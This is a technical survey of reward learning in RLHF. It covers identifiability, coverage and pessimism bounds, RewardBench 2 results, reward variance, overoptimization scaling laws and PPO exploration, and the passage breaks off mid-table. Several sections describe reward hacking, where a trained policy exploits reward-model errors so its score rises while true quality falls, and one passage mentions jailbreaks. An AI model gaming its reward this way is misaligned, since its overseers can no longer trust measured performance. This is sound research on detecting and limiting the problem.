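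Reward differences also add up, so if response A is 1 above B and B is 2 above C, then A is 3 above C, even if nobody has compared A with C. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) points out that when each response has its own separate reward, comparisons determine every difference as long as a chain of compared pairs links all the responses. If the chain is broken, the data can leave the best response undetermined. For example, labelers might compare serious answers with one another and jokes with one another, but never a joke with a serious answer. Adding 10 to the reward of every joke would then change none of the predicted choices in those comparisons, but it could change which response has the highest reward. Adding 10 to every response to a prompt would change neither.

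*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) defines a model of human choice as identifiable if an infinite and exhaustive set of comparisons would reveal a reward function that leads to the same behaviour as the true one. Real datasets are finite, and adding more data of the same kind doesn't make them exhaustive. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes that ambiguity about the reward does no harm if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same outcome. In RLHF, the harmful ambiguity is about responses that labelers rarely or never saw, because the policy may end up producing them.

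### One wrong score in a thousand

In a simple example, one prompt has 1,000 possible responses, all equally likely under the reference policy. Half have a true reward of 1 and the other half have 0. The reward model scores every response correctly except one with a true reward of 0, which it scores 2.

The mean error of this reward model is 2/1,000, or 0.002. Given one good and one worthless response, it scores the good one higher 99.8% of the time. But the response it scores highest overall is worthless, so a policy that always gives that response loses 1 unit of reward every time, the most any policy could lose.

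The KL penalty can prevent this if it is strong enough. The exact solution from the first section weights each response by e^(η · score), so the total weight is 500 · e^η for the good responses, 499 for the worthless ones with correct scores, and e^(2η) for the mis-scored one. Dividing by the sum gives:

| η | Probability of the mis-scored response | Average score from the reward model | Average true reward |
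|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference policy) | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 3.7% | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 23% | 1.22 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 98% | 1.98 | 0.02 |

As the penalty weakens, the average score keeps rising, while the true reward rises and then falls sharply. With the same reward model, the trained policy is clearly better than the reference policy at η = 3 but far worse at η = 10.

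An ordinary accuracy test would almost certainly miss the fault. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer a good response to a worthless one 73.1% of the time here, so even a perfect reward model would correctly predict only 73.1% of their choices on such pairs, compared with 73.0% for the faulty one. With 10,000 test comparisons, the sampling error is about 0.4 percentage points, several times the 0.1-point difference.

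A short inequality explains what went wrong. Write r for the true reward and r̂ for the learned one. The trained policy scores at least as well as the best policy under r̂, since training maximised r̂. It follows that

loss of the trained policy ≤ (average of r − r̂ under the best policy) + (average of r̂ − r under the trained policy).

The same bound holds with the KL penalty included, because the penalty terms cancel. A policy can be bad only if the reward model scores the best policy's responses too low or the trained policy's responses too high. Held-out comparisons from the same source as the training comparisons measure neither error. At η = 10, the trained policy gives the mis-scored response 978 times its original probability, and the average error grows by the same factor, from 0.002 to 1.96.

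Theorists call the condition that limits this factor coverage: the policy that collected the data must give enough probability to the responses that matter.

### What the maximum-likelihood bound covers

The standard way to fit a reward model is maximum likelihood. Zhu and colleagues analysed how far such an estimate can be from the truth. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and response. For a language model, these features could be the outputs of the second-to-last layer, with only the last layer trained. OpenAI, by contrast, trained the whole network.

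In their bound, the error is an average over the dataset. For each compared pair, take the difference in reward that the model predicts and subtract the true difference, then square the result, average over all n pairs and take the square root. With probability at least 1 − δ, this root-mean-square error is at most

C · κ · √((d + log(1/δ)) / n),

where C is a constant and κ is the same constant as in the regret bounds. With 100 features, differences of at most 1 and a million comparisons, the bound is about 0.05 if we ignore C and the logarithm.

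This result is good for the pairs in the dataset, but how much it implies about other pairs depends on the features. Suppose the features are tone and accuracy, and 99% of the compared pairs differ by one unit of tone alone, while the other 1% differ by one unit of accuracy alone. The reward model can then have a root-mean-square error of 0.05 even if its weight on accuracy is off by 0.5, because so few pairs differ in accuracy. If no pairs did, that weight could be anything.

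Zhu and colleagues also showed that the estimate still converges when a laboratory splits each ranking into correlated pairs, as OpenAI did. This result assumes that people rank according to the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. Fitting whole rankings instead makes better use of a large dataset. In simulations with rankings of four and nine responses, it gave smaller errors, and the advantage was greater with nine. Neither method improves the estimate for features that the rankings never test.

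### Pessimism

Zhu and colleagues proved that, with linear rewards, a policy can stay bad however much data is used to fit the reward model. In their example, which has four possible responses, the policy that maximises the maximum-likelihood reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average at every sample size above one.

Suppose there are three responses, good, ordinary and poor, with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Labelers compare the good response with the ordinary one 9,999 times and the poor response with the ordinary one once. The poor response has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, a higher reward for it always fits the data better, so the fitting procedure gives it the highest score allowed, say 3. The policy then chooses the poor response and gets 2 units less reward than it would from the good one. The average loss is about 0.54, and even ten million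 comparisons of the other pair would not reduce it. The model's estimate of the reward difference between the poor and ordinary responses is off by 4, but this is only one comparison in 10,000, so it adds only 0.04 to the root-mean-square error.

Pessimism fixes this case by making the policy maximise the lowest reward that is still plausible given the data, which is the estimated reward minus a margin for uncertainty. A response's margin shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons that include it, so the poor response's margin is about 100 times as wide as the good one's. The poor response therefore ranks last, and the policy picks the good one.

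In terms of the earlier inequality, pessimism removes the second source of loss. If the learned reward is never higher than the true one, the trained policy cannot profit from an overrated response. Only underrating the best policy's responses can still cause a loss, and the bound reflects this. Zhu and colleagues proved that the pessimistic policy loses at most

C · κ · √((d + log(1/δ)) / n) · Λ,

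where Λ measures how poorly the comparisons cover the features of the best policy's responses. In the three-response case, Λ is about 1. If the labelers had instead compared the good response only once, Λ would be about 100, which would cancel the benefit of having 10,000 comparisons.

The coverage condition, that Λ is not too large, applies only to the best policy, so the data need not cover bad responses well. The bound also holds when any other policy replaces the best one in the comparison, so pessimism guarantees a result close to that of the best policy that the data cover well. Zhu and colleagues show that no method can improve on √(d/n) · Λ in the worst case by more than a constant factor. The problem is easier when one response is clearly best. For linear rewards, Zhirui Chen and Vincent Tan designed an algorithm whose loss falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, at a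 rate that depends on how far each response is from the best.

A learner can't identify a good response that the data do not cover at all. Guoxi Chen, Xing Chen and colleagues give an example with four trajectories. The first three have rewards of 0, −0.1 and 0, and the fourth has a reward of 1 because of a feature that the others lack. The dataset compares only the first three. A pessimistic learner assumes the worst about the untested feature, so it never chooses the fourth trajectory, and its reward stays 1 below the best available however large the dataset grows. The plain estimate is no better, because every value for that feature fits the data equally well.

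### When the reward model is a neural network

Pessimism requires a measure of uncertainty, which is hard to compute for a large neural network. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not be directly usable with such networks. They suggest that the KL penalty in InstructGPT has a similar effect, but that similarity does not determine how strong the penalty should be.

The error bound is also weaker for neural networks. When the reward is a curved function of the weights, Zhu and colleagues' bound contains a term that depends on the curvature and doesn't shrink with more data. They left open whether the error itself goes to zero.

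*A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) removes that term, but only if the network can represent the true reward, the weights lie in a sufficiently small region, and every direction in the space of weights affects the predicted differences on the compared pairs. The last condition requires at least as many comparisons as weights. A reward model with a billion weights would need at least a billion comparisons, whereas InstructGPT's rankings yielded at most 1.2 million. In networks with ReLU units, which are common, no amount of data would satisfy this condition, because doubling the weights going into a unit and halving those coming out leaves every score unchanged.

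For linear rewards, the bound from Guoxi Chen and colleagues does not improve on the earlier one. They compare it with a version of the earlier bound in which a regularisation constant stays fixed as the data grow, but Zhu and colleagues had already noted that the constant can shrink or be zero. One step of the new proof also appears to drop a factor of ½, so its constants are unreliable.

However, a small experiment gives some support to the paper's emphasis on coverage. Guoxi Chen and colleagues trained a reward model with 84 weights for a simulated running robot, starting from 100 comparisons. Adding 50 random comparisons raised its accuracy from 73% to 77%, while instead adding 50 that targeted the least-tested direction raised it to 96%.

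RLHF doesn't need to recover the weights, since two networks with different weights can give identical scores. Perhaps a network can score responses well even when its weights are far from identified. The theory above doesn't rule this out or guarantee it.

### The worst case

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, presented at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Lukas Fluri and five co-authors asked which training distributions make low error in the reward model enough to guarantee a good policy. They assumed nothing about how the reward model learns or how the optimiser works. They call a distribution of training data safe if, for every reward model whose mean error on it is at most ε, every policy that is optimal for that reward model has regret below L. A distribution is therefore unsafe if even one reward model meets the error bound but has an optimal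 policy with regret of L or more. Error is measured as a fraction of the range of the true reward, and regret runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

Fluri and colleagues first show that, without regularisation, a distribution that gives some probability to every state and action is safe for a small enough ε. But the required error is proportional to the probability of the rarest state and action, and they show that their bound cannot be relaxed by more than a factor of √2. In the 1,000-response example, scoring a worthless response as highly as a good one requires a total error of at least 1 on those two responses, which is a mean error of 0.001. Any reward model with a smaller mean error would therefore be safe to optimise. For a response with a probability of e^(−100), the corresponding threshold is about 10^(−44).

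If ε is fixed in advance instead, many data distributions are unsafe. A distribution fails whenever some bad policy stays within a region that has less than ε probability under it, because a reward model can be wrong throughout that region and still pass the test. If at least 1/ε bad policies visit separate regions, every distribution fails, since none can put enough probability on all of those regions. The example meets this condition at ε = 0.002 because it has 500 worthless responses, so a mean error of 0.002 would not rule out a bad policy, whatever proportions of responses the laboratory chose to compare.

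Fluri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. A harmful answer can come in many styles, such as another language or text with an emoji in place of every space. Some of these styles will be almost absent from the training data, so a reward model can give a high score to harmful answers in one of them with almost no effect on its measured error.

A reward model with low error can still produce a bad policy when training is regularised. If training penalises departures from the reference policy, low enough error guarantees that the trained policy is better than the reference policy, provided that the data give some probability to everything and the reference policy is not already optimal for the penalised objective. But for any fixed ε and any fixed penalty, a data distribution is unsafe if it gives too little probability to what the worst possible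 policy does. Fluri and colleagues also prove that in RLHF with Bradley–Terry choices, comparisons of responses from the reference policy and a KL penalty, the training data are unsafe if, for every prompt, there is some bad response that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to give. They expect this to be true of real language models, which concentrate most of their probability on a tiny fraction of possible responses.

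The exact solution shows why the penalty can fail to stop the policy from favoring rare responses whose scores are too high. A response with probability p under the reference policy receives about half or more of the trained policy's probability if its score is log(1/p)/η above every other score. The required excess grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, while its effect on the mean error shrinks in proportion to p. With InstructGPT's η = 50 and p = e^(−100), an excess of 2 units is enough, and the mean error is about 10^(−43).

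Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that these results are about what could happen. Their definition doesn't account for how likely training is to produce the harmful reward model. Deep learning often does much better than its worst case, and they expect the same of reward learning. They offer the theorem as a possible explanation for jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, but leave open how much it explains failures in practice.

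There are two reasons to think that the worst case is unusual. First, a neural network does not score each response separately, so comparisons of common responses also affect the scores of rare ones. In the linear setting of Zhu and colleagues, data that test 100 features well are enough to score every possible response, including those nobody has seen. But this works only if the features capture what people care about, and an error in scoring one response can also spread to many others. Second, the theorem assumes a perfect optimiser. PPO starts from the reference policy, so it would never sample a response that has a probability of e^(−100) under that policy. But it could gradually learn to produce such a response if less extreme versions of the same fault also score well.

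### What would certify a policy

If the penalty is strong enough, a low measured error guarantees a low error on the trained policy's responses too. Under the exact solution, no response's probability can grow by more than a factor of e^(η · s), where s is the difference between the reward model's highest and lowest scores. The reward model's average error on the trained policy's responses is therefore at most that factor times its average error on the reference policy's responses. In the 1,000-response example s is 2, so at η = 1 the factor is 7.4 and the average error is at most 0.015. At η = 10 the factor is about 485 million. At InstructGPT's η = 50 it is about 10^43, so the bound guarantees nothing for a penalty that weak.

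Measuring the KL divergence after training is not a substitute. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) note that a policy can have a modest average divergence and still make some response far more likely than before. For instance, a policy with a divergence of at most 1 from the reference policy can give a 10% probability to a response that the reference policy gives less than 1 in 200,000. If the reward model overrates that response by 10 units, this adds less than 0.00005 units to the mean error on the reference policy's responses but 1 unit to the mean error on the trained policy's responses.

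Song and colleagues distinguish two coverage conditions. Global coverage limits how much any policy could raise the probability of any response. Local coverage applies that limit only to policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy. They proved that local coverage is enough for RLHF with a separate reward model and fresh samples, whereas DPO and similar methods need global coverage. DPO's loss does not prevent probability from moving to responses that nobody compared. Adding a KL penalty computed on fresh samples gave better summaries than DPO alone and kept the policy closer to the reference policy. The guarantee for RLHF is consistent with the result of Fluri and colleagues, because it is useful only when the local limit is reasonably small, and rare bad responses can make that limit huge.

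The alternative is to improve coverage by collecting comparisons on responses from the policy being trained. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that policies from partway through training should cover the best policy's responses much better than the original dataset does. New comparisons would also test the reward model on the responses the policy now writes, where overrating does harm. In the example at η = 10, a random sample of ten responses from the trained policy would almost certainly include the worthless one several times, and a labeler would notice at once. The test has to be repeated after each further round of training, because the new policy may exploit a different error in the reward model.

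## Does measured reward-model accuracy predict a better language model?

Researchers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it gives the better response the higher score. The worst-case theory shows that an accurate reward model can still produce a bad policy, but not how often this happens. Researchers can estimate this by training many policies, each with a different reward model, and checking whether the more accurate reward models produce better policies. So far, accuracy has predicted performance well when the reward model only picks among finished responses, but poorly when a policy is trained on its scores.

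### How RewardBench 2 works

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of experiment with a benchmark they built. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which come from real conversations with chatbots and had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. Most prompts come with one correct response and three incorrect ones. The reward model gets a point only if it scores the correct response highest, so random scoring would get 25%.

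The prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions (such as answering without the letter u), mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. Programs checked whether responses followed the precise instructions, and Malik and colleagues verified every mathematics and safety item by hand. For factual accuracy, two language models had to agree on which response was correct. These labels mostly record correctness rather than taste, so disagreement between people limits the scores less than it did for InstructGPT's reward models. The best of the more than 100 reward models that Malik and colleagues tested scored 84.1%.

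### Selection and training

In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N responses and the response that a reward model scores highest is selected, without any change to the language model. Malik and colleagues used Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to write 16 responses to each question from seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. They selected responses with each of 113 reward models. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average test result was 0.87. They chose a fairly weak language model because stronger ones got so many of the 16 responses right that the choice between them mattered little.

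Training gave different results. Malik and colleagues ran PPO on the same language model with each of 17 reward models. Before PPO, the language model averaged 54.1 on a set of nine tests. The table groups the results by how well the reward model matched the language model being trained. The last two columns use different sets of tests, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
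|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built from the policy's own model family, with matching prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three like these, but spoiled with reversed preferences | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two from the same family, with different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points, while one that scored 49.8 raised it by 6.1. Across all 17 runs, the correlation between benchmark score and the result after PPO works out to about 0.72, but without the three spoiled reward models it is about −0.72. The benchmark can therefore identify a terrible reward model, but among the rest, the one with the highest score was not the best to train with.

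Malik and colleagues found that PPO worked best when the reward model and the policy came from the same line of fine-tuned models. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model, but the difference in their fine-tuning was enough to remove most of the benefit. It also mattered whether the reward model had been trained on prompts like those used in PPO. Among the nine reward models that matched the policy in both respects, a 19-point difference in benchmark score had almost no effect on the outcome. The gap between matched and mismatched reward models remained when Malik and colleagues weakened the KL penalty, and scores on four other sets of benchmark data followed the same pattern.

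Malik and colleagues did not establish why lineage matters, but they found that reward models tend to give slightly higher scores to responses from their own base model, which may be part of the reason. The evidence on lineage is thin, since all three mismatched reward models in that group came from a single Llama model. The paper also reports the best checkpoint from each set of runs, so its figures would not show any damage that occurred later in training.

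Other studies have found a similar weakness. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes using GRPO to train the same starting model with each of 17 reward models. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in results. Accuracy on the paper's own benchmark, which matched the tasks more closely, explained more than 60%. *R-Align* (2026) covers reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Verdict accuracy predicted RLHF results poorly, while a score that also accounted for the reasoning had a correlation of 0.947 with those results on one dataset. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) claims that its scores track best-of-N and PPO results better than other benchmarks do. All three positive results come from researchers testing measures they had introduced themselves,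 so independent tests would be more convincing.

### Nearly equal scores make learning slow

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the difference between selection and training. Best-of-N selection depends only on which response scores highest, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. PPO and other policy-gradient methods also depend on how far apart the scores are. If the reward model gives nearly the same score to every response the policy is likely to generate, every advantage is close to zero, the objective is almost flat around the starting point, and training barely changes the policy.

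Razin and colleagues measure the spread of scores by the reward variance. For a prompt x, this is the average of

(r̂(x, y) − m(x))²

over the policy's responses y, where r̂ is the reward model's score and m(x) is the policy's average score on that prompt. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so it places no limit on how small this variance can be.

Suppose a policy splits its probability almost evenly between a good answer and a mediocre one, and hardly ever writes gibberish. An accurate reward model scores the good answer 1, the mediocre answer 0.98 and gibberish 0. A less accurate one scores them 1, 0 and 0.5, so it wrongly puts gibberish above the mediocre answer and ranks only two of the three pairs correctly. With no KL penalty, the policy shifts from the mediocre answer to the good one about 50 times as fast under the less accurate reward model. Gibberish is too rare for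 its score to matter here, so the speed is proportional to the gap between the other two scores, which is 1 under the less accurate model and 0.02 under the accurate one.

The main theorem puts a minimum on the training time. Let v be the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts, and let t be the time until the policy's average reward on some prompt has risen by a fixed amount γ. Then

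t ≥ C · v^(−1/3),

where C depends on γ, the KL weight β, the maximum length of a response and how strongly the network's outputs react to changes in its weights. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the learned one. To prove it, Razin and colleagues show that a low variance makes the gradient small and also prevents it from growing quickly during training. In the example, the variances are 0.0001 and 0.25, so the minimum time differs by a factor of about 14. The actual factor is 50, which is consistent with the theorem because it gives only a lower bound.

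A further theorem shows that, for any starting policy, there is a reward model that ranks every pair correctly but with which training takes arbitrarily long to raise the true reward by γ. There is also one that ranks almost every pair wrongly but with which training achieves the same increase in a time proportional to 1/π₀(y), where y is some good response, because it scores y far above everything else. The proof assumes that training can adjust the probability of each response separately and that it uses exact gradients, neither of which holds for a real language model. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models lead to fast learning and others to slow learning, so the theorem does not imply that accuracy is harmful.

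Since the variance depends on what the policy writes, the best reward model depends on the policy too. For example, a reward model might separate good essays from excellent ones but give every poor essay the same low score. It would be useful for training a policy that already writes good essays and almost useless for one that writes only poor ones. Razin and colleagues prove a version of this in which the starting policy determines which of two reward models is better, even though the starting policies all have the same average true reward.

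Some algorithms partly compensate for low variance in the reward model's scores. Standard GRPO divides the advantages for each prompt by the standard deviation of the scores, which enlarges small gaps between them, along with any noise. Razin and colleagues report that the implications of their theory also hold for GRPO.

### An experiment with seven sources of reward

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used scores from an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying the share of prompts for which the compared responses came from the policy itself. They made a sixth by squeezing ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order, and they also trained a policy on ArmoRM's scores directly. All seven reward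 models used the same overall scale.

| Source of reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
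| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They then trained the policy with RLOO, a relative of REINFORCE that compares each response's score with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. Training with the squeezed version of ArmoRM raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, one of the learned reward models even raised the true reward faster than the original ArmoRM did, although ArmoRM defined the true reward.

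After one pass, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The exact numbers mean little because they come from only a few reward models, including one that Razin and colleagues designed to have low variance.

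The advantage of high variance is also temporary. With longer training, the true reward stopped rising sooner under the learned reward models, and it could fall through reward hacking, in which the reward model's score rises as quality falls. Variance mostly affects how fast the policy improves at first, while accuracy affects how far it can improve before the reward model's errors stop or reverse the gains. Early speed matters because laboratories often train for only a few passes.

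### Do benchmarks just use the wrong responses?

Accuracy may be a poor guide only because benchmarks measure it on other models' responses, whereas the reward model has to score the policy's own. The five trained reward models in the table give this some support. Those trained on fewer of the policy's responses did better on other models' responses but worse on the policy's. Razin and colleagues found that such reward models worked poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, so anyone choosing by an ordinary benchmark would have picked the wrong ones.

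However, accuracy on the policy's responses can't fully explain the results. Those five reward models rank in the same order by accuracy as by variance, so we can't tell from them which of the two mattered. The squeezed version of ArmoRM separates the two, because training with it is still slow even though it is 100% accurate on the policy's own responses, but it is an artificial example.

Razin and colleagues avoided that weakness in an experiment that used four public reward models to train several policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. The reward model that raised true reward the most differed between policies, and it was not always the most accurate one, even when they measured accuracy on the policy's own responses. High reward variance did not guarantee a large gain in true reward either. The reward model that scored lowest on the original RewardBench had the highest variance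 for every policy, and training with it produced the largest increase in the reward it assigned, but true reward did not rise to match.

A year later, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with 13 reward models each, again using ArmoRM as the true reward. Reward-model accuracy on examples from the policy's training set predicted the results much better than accuracy on RewardBench 2 did. Giving more weight to responses that the policy was more likely to write did not consistently improve the predictions.

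Shang and colleagues argue that accuracy should not count all errors equally. In their analysis, a response generally gains probability only if its score is above the policy's current average. When a reward model ranks two responses in the wrong order but scores the worse one below that average, the error does little harm, so their adjusted measure ignores it. It usually predicted the increase in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the rank correlations remained below 0.4 and were sometimes negative.

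Some reward-model errors can speed up learning. In the simplest version of Shang and colleagues' model, the log-weight of each response grows at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is then about −0.82, and the mediocre response's log-weight initially grows about 90 times as fast as the best one's. The policy soon produces the mediocre response almost every time, and then hardly improves because it rarely produces the best one. A reward model that wrongly scored the mediocre response at −1 would avoid this delay. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start.

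They found a similar effect when training Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints at once, with a program checking each response. When one constraint was much easier than the other at the start of training, giving half the reward for satisfying either could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only fully correct responses could teach it both. When the two constraints were about equally easy, both schemes tended to work. Partial credit can still help when the model almost never produces a fully correct response, because otherwise it would rarely get any reward to learn from.

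Shang and colleagues also prove that errors on responses with a low initial probability have little effect on training, but their guarantee covers only a limited amount of training. The initial probability below which an error is negligible shrinks exponentially with training time, so this result is consistent with the worst-case results on rare, overrated responses.

### Overoptimization

When training against an imperfect reward model goes too far, the true reward can level off or fall while the learned score keeps rising, as in the earlier example with 1,000 responses. Researchers call this overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of it at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. The gold model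 labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They kept 10% of the pairs for testing and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized against these smaller models and tracked the gold score.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score, measured from its starting value, closely followed these curves:

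best-of-N: R(d) = d · (a − b · d),

PPO: R(d) = d · (a − b · log d),

where a and b are positive constants fitted separately for each method. Both curves rise, reach a peak and fall. For best-of-N, the peak is at d = a/(2b), and the whole gain has disappeared by the time the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. For PPO, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then confirmed its prediction up to N = 60,000. The PPO formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where it has an infinite slope.

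Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training but reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and amount of data, but they found only weak evidence for this. If they are right, a held-out test is informative when the reward models are trained in the same way on responses from the same policy, which is a much narrower use than ranking public reward models from many sources.

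PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to achieve the same improvement. The divergence for best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is only about 1.8 for N = 16. This leaves little room for overoptimization, which may be another reason RewardBench 2 predicts best-of-N results so well. In these experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping PPO early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings.

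*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the PPO formula for these curves also fits DPO and related methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. Overoptimization can therefore occur even without a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no policy can gain more than

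τ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2qM))),

where q is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit involving M comes from a simple fact: the best of m independent normal draws is typically about τ · √(2 log m) above the average, and M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses. Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons and a policy that come within a constant factor of the limit.

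The test used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters, learned reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The square-root-of-logarithm formula fitted well, with R² between 97% and 99%. Adding data alone therefore raises the limit very slowly. If q = 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises it by only about 21%. The formula also suggests that the KL budget should grow in proportion to log(qM), since a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimization.

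That advice may not carry over directly to PPO. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-N and a direct reweighting of the policy's responses, both of which use KL divergence efficiently. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) used PPO with a reward model trained on about 1,000 comparisons. The formula would give a KL budget of at most about 7.6, but the gold score did not collapse below its starting level until the divergence passed about 200.

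Wolf and colleagues studied whether overoptimization persists after repeating RLHF with new comparisons from the latest policy. They ran four rounds with a policy of 410 million parameters, reward models of 70 and 160 million, and a gold reward model of 7 billion. The gap between learned and gold scores shrank from round to round, and the collapse at high KL divergence disappeared. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

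It worked best to train each new reward model on all the comparisons so far and to restart the policy from the original fine-tuned model each time. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy, it often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization. Its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round, even though the reward model had new data. These models are tiny by current standards, so the result is better evidence about the mechanism than about how many rounds a large model needs.

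The same problem seems to occur without a gold reward model. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares reward models of different sizes in RLHF and finds that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to a better result on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended answers. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its score largely by writing longer responses. With a 72-billion-parameter one, response lengths stayed much more stable, and style-corrected ArenaHard results were better.

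### What a useful measure would combine

A measure that predicts the outcome of training would have to depend on both the reward model and the policy. It would need to use prompts from the planned training run and responses from the policy, and combine the reward model's accuracy on those responses with the spread of the scores it gives them. It should also count some errors more heavily than others, since scoring a bad response above the policy's average does more harm than misranking two responses that training will suppress anyway.

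A label that marks one response as better than another doesn't show how much better it is, and Shang and colleagues suspect that this limits any measure based only on rankings. Asking several people about the same pair would help to show the size of the difference, but benchmark builders would then have to pay for several judgements per pair.

The test would also have to cover responses from later in training. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of learned and gold scores, not just their averages. The mismatch grew again at high KL divergence in every round, including rounds where the averages looked close. A test on the starting policy alone could not have detected this. Stronger best-of-N selection can produce some of these responses without training, although PPO may expose different faults.

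Nobody has yet validated such a combined measure against human judgements for a wide range of policies. Most of these experiments used another reward model as the ground truth, so they don't capture human disagreement or any faults that the two reward models share. For now, Malik and colleagues recommend taking the data and training method behind a high-scoring reward model on a leaderboard and applying them to the base model and prompts that the policy will use, rather than using the finished reward model itself.

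## Can PPO carry out deep exploration?

Collecting new comparisons helps only if the policy writes responses worth comparing. PPO learns from samples of the current policy, so a response that the policy almost never writes has no effect on training, however good it is. Wu and Sun therefore asked whether PPO is sufficient for deep exploration. Theory and small experiments both indicate that in general it is not. The importance of this limit for RLHF depends on the task. Deep exploration has little to offer for single replies, but long conversations and agents that use tools can require it.

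### A chest behind twenty choices

Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, call exploration deep if it considers both what an action reveals immediately and how it affects later chances to learn. Their example is a boat on a square grid, say with 20 rows and 20 columns. The boat starts in the top-left cell, and at each step it moves down one row and either left or right. Two buttons steer it, but the one that moves it right varies from cell to cell, and the learner can find out which it is only by pressing one. A chest in the bottom-right corner is equally likely to hold treasure, with a reward of 1, or a bomb, with a reward of −1. To open it, the boat must go right at all 20 steps, and each move right subtracts 0.0005 from the total reward.

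A learner that presses buttons at random opens the chest with probability (1/2)^20, or about once in 1,048,576 episodes. A learner that plans needs at most 20 episodes. It goes right wherever it knows the button and guesses elsewhere. Even a wrong guess reveals the correct button, so each episode takes it at least one cell further. Osband and colleagues worked out the learning time for several kinds of exploration, which gives these figures for two sizes of grid:

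| Method | Episodes with 20 steps | Episodes with 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
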